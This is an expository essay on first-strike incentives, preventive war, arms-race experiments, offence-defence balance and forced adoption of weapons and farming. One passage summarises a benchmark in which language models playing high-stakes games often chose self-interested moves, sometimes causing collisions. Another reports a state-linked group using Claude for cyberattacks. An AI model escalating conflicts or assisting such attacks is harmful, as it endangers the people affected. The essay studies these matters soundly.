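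Suppose war costs each side 0.15 of the value of what they are dividing. If A wins with probability 0.60 when it strikes first and 0.40 when B does, A needs a share of at least 0.45 to keep the peace, and B will accept A having up to 0.55. Neither side gains by attacking if A's share is between those figures. If the probabilities are instead 0.75 and 0.25, A needs at least 0.60 but B will accept A having at most 0.40, so under any division at least one side gains by striking first.

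The two cases are games described earlier. The table shows each side's payoff if the two start from an even split and are equally likely to win when both attack at once.

| | 0.60 against 0.40 | 0.75 against 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Striking first | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Both strike at once | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Being struck first | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma and the left-hand column is a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, a side does better to strike if it thinks the chance of the other striking is above one third. A safe division may therefore exist and still fail in a panic.

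Lowering the costs of war has the same effect as increasing the reward for surprise. If costs fell to 0.05 for each side, even the left-hand case would have no safe division. But Fearon pointed out that people also use "offensive advantage" for weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely, and such weapons can make war less attractive to states that care mostly about survival.

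He doubted that the extreme case has caused many wars by itself. European governments had lived at peace before July 1914 with the same armies and railways, and the advantage of moving first became a concern only late in the crisis. He thought it more likely that a first-strike advantage shrinks the range of safe agreements, which raises the risk that other problems, such as bluffing, will end in war.

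The 1904 war between Japan and Russia shows one way this can happen. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and made no real concessions. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even, provided it attacked at once. Japan might have won concessions by convincing Russia of its strength, but explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

### Fighting now for fear of later

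A state can also attack because it expects to be weaker in the future. This is a preventive war, whereas a state starts a pre-emptive war because it thinks it is about to be attacked. In a preventive war, the two sides face a commitment problem. Both would prefer some agreement to war, but at least one will have reason to break it later and cannot convincingly promise not to.

In Fearon's version, A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and each values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. A wins a war with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next period on. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would rather concede than fight over. The best A can do today is to give B the whole of the first period's prize. B still prefers to attack immediately if

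δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*B(1 − δ)²

If δ = 0.9, the whole stream of prizes is worth 10. When A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.40 to 0.45, B keeps the peace if war would cost it at least 0.5, or half of one period's prize. When A's chance is about to rise to 0.60 instead, a jump four times as large, war must cost B at least 5 to deter it, which is ten times as much. The formula does not apply to this larger jump because A's later demand cannot exceed the whole prize.

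Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that preventive war, pre-emptive attack and conflict over territory that would make its owner stronger share a mechanism in which a large and rapid shift in power leads to war. With a first-strike advantage, the shift happens in the time it takes to attack, and a side's probability of winning can fall from 0.75 to 0.25 because it waited instead of striking first.

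Powell's account also fits cases where better information made war more likely. In the 1930s, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it made larger and larger concessions. By the summer of 1939, it was more certain of his aims and more willing to fight. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle to a settlement, learning more should have made one more likely.

In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Fearon noted that Russia might have gained by promising to show restraint in the Balkans later, but nobody could have enforced the promise. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he treated their fear as one reason they risked war, not as the war's sole cause. He added that a rising state can sometimes do better by limiting its own growth, if other states can see it doing so.

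### Nuclear weapons in both directions

Nuclear weapons can make a first strike pointless or tempting, depending on how they are based. A missile submarine at sea is very hard to find, so an attacker must expect retaliation whatever it destroys on land. The early submarine missiles were also too inaccurate to destroy missiles in underground silos, so they were of little use for a first strike. In Fearon's terms, they reduced the gain from attacking first and enormously raised the cost of war.

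Putting multiple warheads on missiles in fixed silos rewards striking first. Suppose each side has 100 such missiles and a warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 80 silos and has nothing left against the 20 surviving missiles. With ten warheads per missile, it can fire 20 missiles, aim two warheads at each silo and destroy 96, which leaves it with 80 missiles against 4. A missile with ten warheads is also a more valuable target, so its owner has more reason to fire it before it is destroyed.

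This calculation overstates the temptation to strike first, because the four surviving missiles carry forty warheads, enough to ruin any country. A missile defence would increase the temptation, because it might stop a retaliation that small. This is why many arms-control experts thought that defending cities against missiles, though it sounds harmless, was destabilising.

Vulnerable missiles are also dangerous because they leave leaders little time to think. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw what looked like five American missiles on his early-warning system. He judged it a false alarm, partly by guesswork, and did not pass the warning on. A government that is sure its forces will survive an attack can wait to find out whether a warning is real.

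### What people do when they can strike first

*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports an experiment in which 228 Australian students played in fixed pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first twelve, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could spend AU$1 on a token, which stood for a rocket. In any round, a player could pay AU$1.50 to "deactivate" the other. If the player with more tokens did this, the other lost all earlier lottery winnings and 90% of any later ones, and could not strike back. A player with fewer tokens who tried it deactivated only themselves. If the two had equal numbers, a strike deactivated both, as in a nuclear exchange.

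Players bought tokens and struck, even though striking brought no direct reward. If they had all cared only about money, and had known this about each other, they would never have done either.

| Version | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on tokens per player |
|---|---|---|
| Base: both start equal and see each other's tokens | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Hidden: neither sees the other's tokens | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
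| Asymmetry: one starts half a token ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Trade: as Asymmetry, but the pair can also share AU$7 each round | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

In the Base version, 12 pairs bought tokens in every round and stayed exactly level, and no one in these pairs struck. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead. The leader struck in 13 of these pairs, and in nine of the 13 the strike came as soon as the lead appeared.

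Hiding the stocks nearly ended the strikes but did not reduce arming. In 16 of the hidden pairs, one player was ahead at some point, but neither knew it, and none of those leaders struck. All three strikes came when stocks were level, so they destroyed both players, and one was a mistake. Uncertainty about whether an attack would succeed deterred strikes better here than a visible arsenal did. Real rivals spy on each other, though, and a government that believes its spies may be less cautious than a student who doesn't know the other player's stock.

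The half-token head start made a balance impossible. Most of the strikes in that version came when the gap was only half a token, and seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half. A narrow, contestable lead was thus more dangerous than a wide one. The difference in strikes between the Base and Asymmetry versions is only just statistically significant. The effect of trade is much clearer. Its baseline is the 70% in the Asymmetry version, because trading pairs had the same uneven start.

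Of the players who bought tokens in the first two versions, 82% said afterwards that they did so for safety, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to attack. Fear may have motivated the strikes, but so may the wish to save money, since removing a rival also saved the cost of further tokens. Three players struck in the last round, when neither motive applied.

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had 470 Chinese students play a two-stage game. In each stage, a "rising" player offers a "declining" player some part of 10 tokens, and the declining player either accepts or fights for all 20. Fighting costs each side 5 tokens. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only a 30% chance in the second.

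Fighting at once is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player, but the rising player can hand over at most 10 in the first stage. The declining player can't rely on a promise of more in the second stage, when it could expect only 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 token from fighting, so it should fight in the first stage every time.

| Version | War in theory | War in practice |
|---|---|---|
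| Baseline | always | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift (from 70% to 30%) | never | 41.0% |
| Second-stage promise is binding | never | 44.3% |
| Free chat before each round | always | 28.9% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | always | 37.4% |
| War costs each side 9 | never | 26.8% |
| War costs each side 1 | always | 71.8% |

The shift in power, the lack of commitment and the cost of war all moved behaviour in the direction theory predicted, but by much less. In the baseline, many players whose power was declining took a guaranteed 10 tokens over a gamble that paid 15 or lost 5, as cautious people would.

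Chat worked better than a binding promise. Rising players who could make one still offered too little in 42% of cases, while pairs who talked often settled on an equal split, either 10 and then 0, or 5 and then 5. The second split relies on trust, because the rising player could keep everything in the second stage. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 about 66% of the time without chat and 31% with it. Students risking a few yuan have less to lose from misplaced trust than governments do, so the size of this effect is a poor guide to diplomacy.

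### When AI models play

People increasingly use AI models to advise on decisions or to act for them, so it matters how the models behave in these games. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each structured as a simple two-party game. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding them up. The researchers had each of 15 models play both sides and counted how often the two sides reached the best joint outcome.

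The average was 61%. It was 77% in games of chicken, 57% in stag hunts and 47% in prisoner's dilemmas, where individual models ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. When the models saw only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, without the story, they chose the self-interested option about 91% of the time.

A neutral mediator who recommended an action to each side raised the rate of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. Messages and contracts helped on average but backfired in the game of chicken. Models often drove straight when told that the other party would swerve, and head-on collisions rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. This is ordinary self-interest, since the best reply to a rival who swerves is to drive straight.

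The benchmark measures single choices in written scenarios. The models could not build up weapons over time or see a rival fall behind, so the results do not show how they would handle a first-strike advantage like the one in Abbink and colleagues' game. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

### Does new technology favour attack?

New military technology has favoured attackers in some periods and defenders in others, although people often say it favours the attacker. Stone castles gave defenders the advantage in medieval Europe, and heavy guns took it away at the end of the fifteenth century. Better fortresses restored it in the seventeenth. Machine guns helped defenders in 1914, and tanks helped attackers in 1940.

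Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe suggested in 2019 that the balance between attack and defense depends on how much both sides have invested as well as on the kind of weapon. They argued that growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. If two small armies face each other across a long border, the defender can't cover all of it, so when both armies grow, the attacker can send more troops through the gaps. Once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line, further growth on both sides makes a breakthrough harder.

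They applied this to flaws in software, which an attacker can exploit and a defender can repair. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds the same share *f* of them. The attacker can exploit the flaws that it found but the defender missed, which number 100 × *f* × (1 − *f*) on average.

| Share each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use | Chance of having at least one |
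|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | almost certain |
| 50% | 25 | almost certain |
| 90% | 9 | almost certain |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better search tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. But an attacker may need only one flaw, in which case the defender is not safe until both sides find nearly all of them. The calculation also assumes that defenders install every patch and that nobody adds new flaws, and neither is true of most software in use.

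AI is now speeding up the search on both sides. At an American government competition in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real ones. Three months later, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. According to *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), falling costs have since put AI attack tools within reach of every kind of attacker.

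Bono's argument is that the outcome depends less on who has the better AI than on whether defenders share what they see. He compares how much an extra unit of the attacker's AI raises the chance of a break-in with how much an extra unit of the defender's lowers it. Before either side has invested, the ratio is

*R* = *r* × *N*^ρ / (1 + γ(*N* − 1))

Here *r* is the ratio for a single entry point and *N* is the number of entry points. The exponent ρ is 1 if the defender has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the entry points and 0 if its attention grows with *N*. The quantity γ ranges from 0, where a warning at one entry point does not help the others, to 1, where it helps them all equally.

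Suppose *r* is 0.5, so that defence is twice as effective as attack at a single point, and let *N* be 10 and ρ be 1. With no sharing, *R* is 5 and the attacker has a large advantage. With full sharing, *R* falls to 0.5. The two sides are level when γ is about 0.44. If AI can watch every entry point without dividing the defender's attention, so that ρ is 0, *R* is at most 0.5 even with no sharing. The same technology can therefore favour either side, depending on how defenders organise themselves.

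This result is theoretical, and Bono does not measure any of these quantities. He also shows that a defender's spending can make AI more worthwhile to the attacker, because the attacker then has more defences to wear down. He suggests, without a formal proof, that defenders are in something like a collective trap. Each spends heavily on its own protection, which partly just diverts attackers to other targets, and too little on shared warnings, which would help everyone.

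An attacker who knows of a secret software flaw also has a reason to act soon, because the flaw loses its value once the defender repairs it. But unlike a strike on missile silos, most software attacks leave the victim able to hit back, which limits what the attacker gains by going first.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the most worrying version of the claim about technology and attack. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He wrote that today's world has little ability to stop individuals from doing harm in secret or to solve the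 hardest problems of cooperation between states, and that it includes people with every sort of motive.

He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be ruinous. He distinguished four kinds of vulnerability:

- Type 1: a very destructive tool becomes so easy to make that a few malicious people are enough. Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
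- Type 2a: powerful states can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so, as they would if each could safely destroy the other by striking first.
- Type 2b: a great many people each gain from doing slightly harmful things that together bring ruin, as in a much worse form of global warming.
- Type 0: a technology carries a hidden danger, so that people cause a disaster by accident when they first use it.

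Types 2a and 2b are collective traps, and Type 2a is Fearon's condition on a world scale. Type 1 is different because it needs only a few people who want destruction, even if everyone else cooperates perfectly.

Bostrom claimed only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that the hypothesis is false. Critics can fairly reply that this is little help in estimating how likely a ruinous invention is. Several of his remedies are also alarming. For Type 1 he considered constant surveillance of everyone, and for the other types a form of global government strong enough to overrule states. Either could make a worldwide tyranny possible and very hard to remove, a danger Bostrom acknowledged. Whether to adopt such remedies depends on how likely a ruinous invention is and how likely the remedies are to lead to tyranny, and nobody can estimate either probability well.

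Another objection is that people who want mass death are rare and usually bad at causing it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, but its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed fewer than twenty people. The attack is good evidence of how hard mass killing was with the tools of 1995, but weaker evidence about tools that need less skill, the kind Bostrom had in mind.

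The urn also leaves out how inventions affect one another. A later technology can protect people from an earlier one, as vaccines and software patches do, so speeding up protective inventions may be an alternative to universal surveillance. This works only if the protection comes in time. The United States used the atomic bomb in 1945 but did not send its first submarine armed with long-range nuclear missiles on patrol until 1960. For much of that time, American and Soviet nuclear forces depended on bombers that a surprise attack could have destroyed on the ground.

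## Forced adoption and dependence: how a tool spreads and why it stays

Ordinary inventions can spread even among people who would rather have done without them. One way this happens is forced adoption, in which groups take up a tool because rivals defeat, displace or absorb those who lack it. Guns are the clearest example. Dependence is a separate process that keeps a tool in use after it has spread, because people have arranged so much of their lives around it that giving it up would be disastrous, even without rivals. The clearest example is farming.

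### The parable of the tribes

The best-known account of forced adoption is Andrew Schmookler's book *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), which describes several imaginary tribes living within reach of one another. All of them can have peace if all choose it. But suppose one wants conquest. It may destroy one neighbour and take its land, and subjugate another and reshape it to serve the conqueror. A third may flee to poorer country, leaving its land to the aggressor. A fourth may stay and fight, but it can hold out only by matching the aggressor's weapons and organisation, so it becomes more like the aggressor. In all four cases, the aggressor's ways spread to more territory.

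In the adoption game, imitation corresponds to adoption and the other three outcomes are forms of the loss *l*. Schmookler adds that nobody has to weigh these payoffs. Even if every tribe acts from habit, the tribes that cannot defend themselves disappear, leaving those with the weapons.

This spread can take a very long time. Suppose groups with a new weapon hold 1% of a region, and the ratio of their land to everybody else's grows by 10% each generation. They hold half the region after about 48 generations and 99% after about 96, which is 2,400 years at 25 years a generation. If the ratio grows by 50% each generation, they reach 99% in under 600 years. In any one of those centuries, peaceful and warlike societies would exist side by side. Schmookler stressed that weaker societies can survive for centuries before a stronger one reaches them.

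He also argued that selection can favour power even when people don't care mainly about power. When soot blackened the trees of industrial Britain, birds ate the pale moths and the species darkened, but moths' lives did not come to centre on being dark.

This theory is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how long the process takes, so any peaceful society that still exists may just not have been affected yet. A fair test needs a weapon that arrived among many independent groups at a known date, with some record of which groups had it and when.

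### Muskets in New Zealand

Māori tribes, or iwi, in New Zealand fought hand to hand with weapons of wood and stone before European traders sold them muskets. The first muskets were slow and unreliable. In about 1807 Ngāpuhi, a northern iwi, used a few against their rivals Ngāti Whātua and lost badly. According to RNZ's *The Musket Wars*, the Ngāti Whātua leader Murupaenga ordered his men to drop to the ground when Ngāpuhi raised their guns, and they closed in before Ngāpuhi could reload. Hongi Hika, later Ngāpuhi's most famous commander, lost two brothers in the battle.

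Ngāpuhi went on buying guns anyway. By 1818 they had enough to raid far to the south, and in 1821 Hongi acquired about 300 more, according to NZHistory. Over the next four years he defeated iwi around Auckland, Thames, the Waikato and Rotorua, and finally Ngāti Whātua. Ngāpuhi then lost their advantage. Ngāti Pāoa, which Hongi had defeated in 1821, helped to beat a Ngāpuhi war party in 1828, and further Ngāpuhi expeditions failed in 1831 and 1832. Defenders rebuilt their fortified villages, or pā, with trenches and firing positions. Te Papa's *War, migration, and change* dates a series of uneasy truces to about 1830, when almost every iwi had muskets.

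All of Schmookler's outcomes occurred. Ngāpuhi took captives and made them produce goods to trade for more muskets. Ngāi Tahu, in the South Island, armed themselves and became much harder to attack. Ngāti Toa lost their home at Kāwhia in 1821 and moved south to the Kāpiti coast. Unlike the worthless land people retreat to in the parable, Kāpiti had better access to European ships. Ngāti Toa used it as a base for conquering others, which spread the war to new places.

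The worst case came in 1835, when Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama invaded the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres to the east. The Moriori who lived there had a long-standing law against killing and decided in council to keep it. The invaders killed roughly 300 of about 1,700 people and enslaved the rest.

Guns were very expensive. Keane's *Musket wars* puts the price of one musket in 1820 at 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs. Iwi also paid in timber, fish and, according to DigitalNZ's *The Musket Wars 1818*, preserved human heads. Pole's *Flax/Harakeke* reports that people at Tauranga paid in pigs and potatoes until 1829 and mainly in flax after that. In 1830 Kāpiti Island alone sent 102 tons of flax to Sydney.

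The burden was heaviest while an iwi was trying to catch up. Keane describes how an iwi first had a few poor guns, then bought hundreds, and finally had as many as it needed and could return to normal production. Even then it depended on European traders for powder, lead and repairs.

Nobody knows how many people died in the wars. Keane suggests around 20,000, from direct and indirect causes. Te Ara's *Population changes, 1769–1840* estimates perhaps 700 war deaths a year between 1810 and 1840, or 21,000 in total, out of about 120,000 deaths from all causes. Disease killed more people than the wars did. The share of the population that died in the wars is even less certain. Te Ara favours a population of 100,000 in 1769, but Victoria University of Wellington's *Ongoing endeavour to establish NZ's 1769 population* (2019) cites visitors' estimates for the 1820s that range from 130,000 to more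 than 500,000. Twenty thousand deaths would be 20% of the lowest figure and less than 4% of the highest.

Historians also dispute how much the muskets mattered. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* summarises Angela Ballara's argument that iwi were settling old scores according to custom, would have fought with or without guns, and merely killed more people with them. Pole objects that this is rather like saying that Europeans had always fought each other and gunpowder just raised the casualties. Ballara and James Belich give more weight to the potato. Custom required men to grow the traditional sweet potato, but women and captives could grow European potatoes, which freed men to fight for longer and fed war parties on the march.

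Ballara's argument is about why people fought, not why nearly every iwi gave up so much to get guns. Forced adoption is a good explanation for that. Ngāpuhi's easy victories came in the short period when they had plenty of muskets and most of their rivals did not, which custom alone would not predict. But iwi could sometimes choose to fight without guns. Keane describes an 1819 battle in which northern and southern Ngāpuhi, who were close kin, used traditional weapons to limit deaths.

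### Guns and captives in West Africa

In eighteenth-century West Africa, a state could not defend itself without firearms. It had to buy them from European traders, and the one export those traders always wanted was slaves. States therefore raided their neighbours for captives to exchange for guns, which they needed to defend themselves against such raids. The economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described this trap in 1974 as "raid or be raided", and historians call it the gun-slave cycle.

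Britain's Royal African Company shipped about 2,600 firearms a year to Africa in the early 1680s. A century later, British traders were shipping 150,000 to 200,000 a year. Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, tested the cycle with yearly figures from 1699 to 1807. He used gunpowder as a proxy for guns because British customs officers recorded gunpowder separately, but not guns. Gunpowder exports and the number of captives that British ships bought rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.80.

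Powder and captives may have increased together only because the trade as a whole grew. To test this, Whatley estimated the usual long-run relationship between powder, captives and the total value of goods shipped, then examined what happened after one of them departed from it. Purchases of captives rose after a year of unusually large powder shipments, and powder shipments kept growing for two or three years after a rise in captives. He reports that, over five years, a 1% increase in powder led to a combined 50% increase in captives, but his equations are in logarithms, so the figure makes sense only as an increase of about half a percent. Even on that reading, doubling the powder would have meant many more captives.

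The evidence is suggestive but not strong. In Whatley's simplest analysis, an effect of powder on the next year's captives as large as the one he found would appear by chance about one time in five. The chance falls to about one in twenty when he gives more weight to years when British traders dominated their main ports, where less of the powder would have gone into captures for French or Portuguese buyers. He also repeated the analysis with 17 other kinds of goods in place of gunpowder. Most had no clear effect, but four did: wrought iron (which may have included guns), glass, one class of textiles, and miscellaneous manufactures. Chance alone might produce one or two such results, so part of the effect he attributes to powder may come from the appeal of trade goods in general.

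One of Whatley's checks uses the ends of European wars, when British powder mills had spare capacity and sold cheaply to Africa. In those conditions, 10% more powder led to nearly 2% more captives the following year. But peace also released ships and sailors for the slave trade, which could have raised the number of captives even without the extra powder.

*The Slave Trade and Conflict in Africa, 1400-2000* (Boxell, Dalton and Leung, 2019) compared places that were cheap to trade with and places that were expensive as foreign demand for slaves rose and fell, and found that the slave trade increased conflict. This supports the link between slaving and war but does not isolate the effect of guns.

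Many specialists think the cycle is too simple. John Thornton argued that African rulers bought guns because they were building larger armies for reasons of their own. A review, *Giacomo Macola, The Gun in Central Africa* (2018), describes Macola's similar view that elites and their warriors adopted or resisted guns according to their own politics. Sharman's *Something New out of Africa* (2023) rejects the older idea that Europeans forced Africans into the trade by controlling the supply of weapons. There were too many sellers for that. The sellers were also in a trap. A Dutch trader complained in 1703 that selling guns gave Africans "a knife to cut our own throats", but that if the Dutch stopped, the English, Danes and Brandenburgers would carry on.

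Sharman still finds that competition between states spread the practice, because rulers could best protect themselves from slaving states by building their own. In several West African states, Muslim reformers who had protested against the sale of Muslims to Europeans took power and then sold captives themselves, because no other export brought as quick a return. The Asante state began as a defensive league of Akan clans against a stronger neighbour, Denkyira. After getting guns and winning its independence in 1701, it expanded by conquest and stopped weapons from reaching the peoples to its north.

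But selection for power was far from complete. Sharman estimates that perhaps half of Africa's people lived in stateless societies, which survived alongside the slaving states until the twentieth century. Whatley notes that they bought weapons, but also built walls, moved to rugged country or paid tribute. The slaving states were also fragile. They paid their soldiers and followers with the proceeds from selling captives, so a defeat that interrupted the supply could bring down the state.

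### Cavalry and the growth of large states

If selection for power works over millennia, it should show up in the map of ancient states. *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) tests this with a computer model. The model divides Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres across and runs from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Each farmed square begins as an independent community, which can gain or lose costly institutions that help large numbers of strangers cooperate, such as a bureaucracy. Communities attack their neighbours and merge into states when they win, and states without enough of these institutions tend to break up.

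In one simulation, military technology starts at the edge of the Eurasian steppe, where horse-riding nomads lived, and spreads from one map square to the next. An attacker with better technology is more likely to impose its own institutions on the people it defeats. War therefore preserves these institutions, which are hard to maintain and would otherwise decay.

The model accounted for about 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared, a strong fit for so few inputs. Without the spread of military technology from the steppe, it accounted for about 16%. However, the researchers chose where the technology began, and the edge of the steppe may have favoured large states for other reasons, such as trade. A later model, described in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, added nomadic confederations and population cycles and also reproduced much of the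 growth in the size of states.

Causation may run partly the other way. *Rise of the war machines* describes a rival view that weapons improve as part of a general growth in technology, driven by larger and better-connected populations. The trend can also reverse. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have often become smaller and simpler, although increases in complexity have been more common.

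Levine and Modica argue in *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies* that conflict favours whichever institutions produce the most "free resources", meaning output left over after a society has fed its people and given them enough reason to work. Suppose two societies each produce 100 units of food. One leaves 90 with its farmers and has 10 for soldiers, while the other leaves 70 and has 30. The farmers are better off in the first society, but the second is more likely to win a war between them.

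### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan is the usual counterexample to this pattern. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, local smiths soon copied them, and warlords used thousands in the civil wars that followed. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese then chose to give up this superior weapon and return to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, concentrated gunmaking in a few places and ordered fewer guns, and the samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a nobleman from a distance.

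Historians have found that guns remained common in Tokugawa Japan. Regional lords kept arsenals, and samurai continued to study gunnery. Both sides used firearms in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. Farmers kept guns to protect their crops from boar and deer, and the historian David Howell has argued that villagers may have owned more guns than the samurai.

Tokugawa Japan kept its guns but stopped trying to improve them once its wars ended. The Tokugawa had beaten their last serious rivals by 1615, and no foreign power attacked Japan for more than two centuries. A lord lost nothing by keeping old matchlocks, since his neighbours had the same ones and the shogun would punish anybody who started a fight. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and the regional lords hurried to buy and copy modern weapons. The episode is better evidence that a secure peace can suspend the pressure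 to adopt new weapons than that a society can ignore that pressure.

### Why farmers could not go back

A tool can also become impossible to give up even when nobody is threatening anybody. Farming became impossible to give up because of population growth, and the basic argument comes from the English economist Thomas Malthus.

Suppose income per head is *A*/√*N*, where *A* is the level of technology and *N* is the population. Because more people must share the same land, quadrupling the population halves income per head. The population grows when income is above the subsistence level of 1 and shrinks when it is below. With *A* = 10, the population settles at 100. Now a new tool doubles *A* to 20.

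| Stage | *A* | Population | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Just after it arrives | 20 | 100 | 2 |
| After the population has grown | 20 | 400 | 1 |
| Just after people lose the tool | 10 | 400 | 0.5 |

The first people to get the tool double their income, so adopting it is a good decision. Their descendants are four times as numerous and back at subsistence. If the descendants lose the tool, each has half of what they need to live, and three quarters of them must die or leave before income returns to subsistence.

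Population growth can erode the gains so slowly that people don't notice. If the population grows by 1% a year when income is 2, and proportionately more slowly as income falls towards 1, income is still about 1.33 after 140 years and 1.04 after 500.

The hockey players who wanted a helmet rule could have escaped their trap by voting, but the farmers in this example would starve even if all 400 agreed to give up the tool. The tool may not have made them worse off, since their income is the same as their ancestors' was and some people would count the extra 300 lives as a gain. Their situation is a collective trap in the strict sense only if the tool also brings some harm that income doesn't measure, such as disease, and if a smaller population could still live the old way.

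The example also assumes that the tool made people richer at first, which may not have been true of farming. In *Cultivation of Cereals by the First Farmers Was Not More Productive Than Foraging*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2011) used records of foragers and of farmers with hand tools to compare how much food energy each got for an hour's work. He allowed for processing and storage, and adjusted for the delay and risk that come with a harvest. His central estimate for early cereal farming was about three fifths of that for foraging. The data come mostly from recent peoples, so they are a rough guide to the first farmers, but they make it hard to argue that farming spread because it was an easier way to get food.

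Bowles suggested that farming may have spread because it supported larger populations and helped groups fight. A hectare of cereals feeds more people than a hectare of wild land, even if each person works harder. In the example above, 400 farmers live beside 100 foragers and could probably take their land.

How farming began is still a puzzle. In *Coevolution of Farming and Private Property During the Early Holocene*, Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi (2013) pointed out that mobile foragers usually share food, so someone who cleared a field would have had to share the harvest with people who had done none of the work. Private property would have solved that, but it made little sense without farming, because foragers could not easily fence off wild animals and scattered plants. In their simulations, farming and private property rarely appeared together, but once they had, both tended to persist because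 people could mark out and defend crops, houses and livestock. Farming and foraging therefore have the same structure as the two stable outcomes of a stag hunt, although farming, which spread, need not have been better for the people who lived by it.

### Was farming a mistake?

In a 1987 essay, the biologist Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Much of his evidence came from skeletons. A 1984 collection edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos included studies from about twenty regions, most of which reported more signs of infection and poor nutrition after people began to farm. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) combined bone measurements and ancient DNA from 167 Europeans, and found that early farmers were about 3.8 centimetres shorter than the foragers who came before them, after adjusting for genetic differences.

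But skeletal evidence can be misleading. James Wood and colleagues argued in 1992 that a skeleton with signs of disease may belong to someone who was strong enough to survive an illness for years, while a weaker person died before it could mark the bone. More damaged skeletons could therefore be a sign of better survival. Cemeteries of growing populations also contain many young people because so many children were born, which can make life look shorter than it was. These objections weaken the evidence from lesions more than the evidence from height. The decline also varied by region, and researchers have found little sign of it in parts of Southeast Asia.

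Nobody decided to adopt farming, so "mistake" is an odd word for it. Cereals in the Near East took about two or three thousand years to become fully domesticated, and David Graeber and David Wengrow argued in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that people moved in and out of farming during that time without getting stuck. Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller found a later case in Britain, where many people largely stopped growing cereals from about 3300 BCE and relied more on hazelnuts and livestock. But Britain's population seems to have been falling too, which is when, according to the Malthusian argument, going back should be possible.

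The strongest reply to Diamond is that living standards eventually rose above subsistence. In the past two centuries, production grew faster than population, birth rates fell, and life expectancy at birth rose to about twice what it was among foragers, largely because far fewer children die. These gains came too late for the hundreds of generations of farmers in between. Population growth has also made people much more dependent on farming, since eight billion people could not live by hunting and gathering.

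### Progress traps and other general theories

Several writers have tried to fit cases like these into one theory. In *A Short History of Progress* (2004), Ronald Wright introduced the term "progress trap" for a success that leads to ruin when people carry it too far. He wrote that hunters made progress when they learned to kill two mammoths instead of one, but too much progress when they learned to drive a whole herd over a cliff. He also cited Sumer, where irrigation fed the first cities but slowly filled the soil with salt.

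Some of Wright's examples show plain shortsightedness rather than collective traps, and later evidence casts doubt on others. He described Easter Island as a society that felled its last trees and collapsed. A 2024 study of ancient DNA from 15 islanders found no sign of a population crash in the 1600s. The disaster historians can document came in the 1860s, when slave raids and epidemics struck the island.

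Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the Polycrisis*, borrowed the biological idea of an evolutionary trap, which is behaviour that once helped an animal but harms it after its surroundings change. They listed 14 "Anthropocene traps" for humanity as a whole. These include farming that relies on very few crops, growth pursued for its own sake, infrastructure that locks in fossil fuels, weapons that could end civilisation, and machines that act outside human control. They judged 12 of the 14 to be well advanced. The exceptions were autonomous technology and the loss of local social ties as life moves online. They concluded that most of the traps make others worse.

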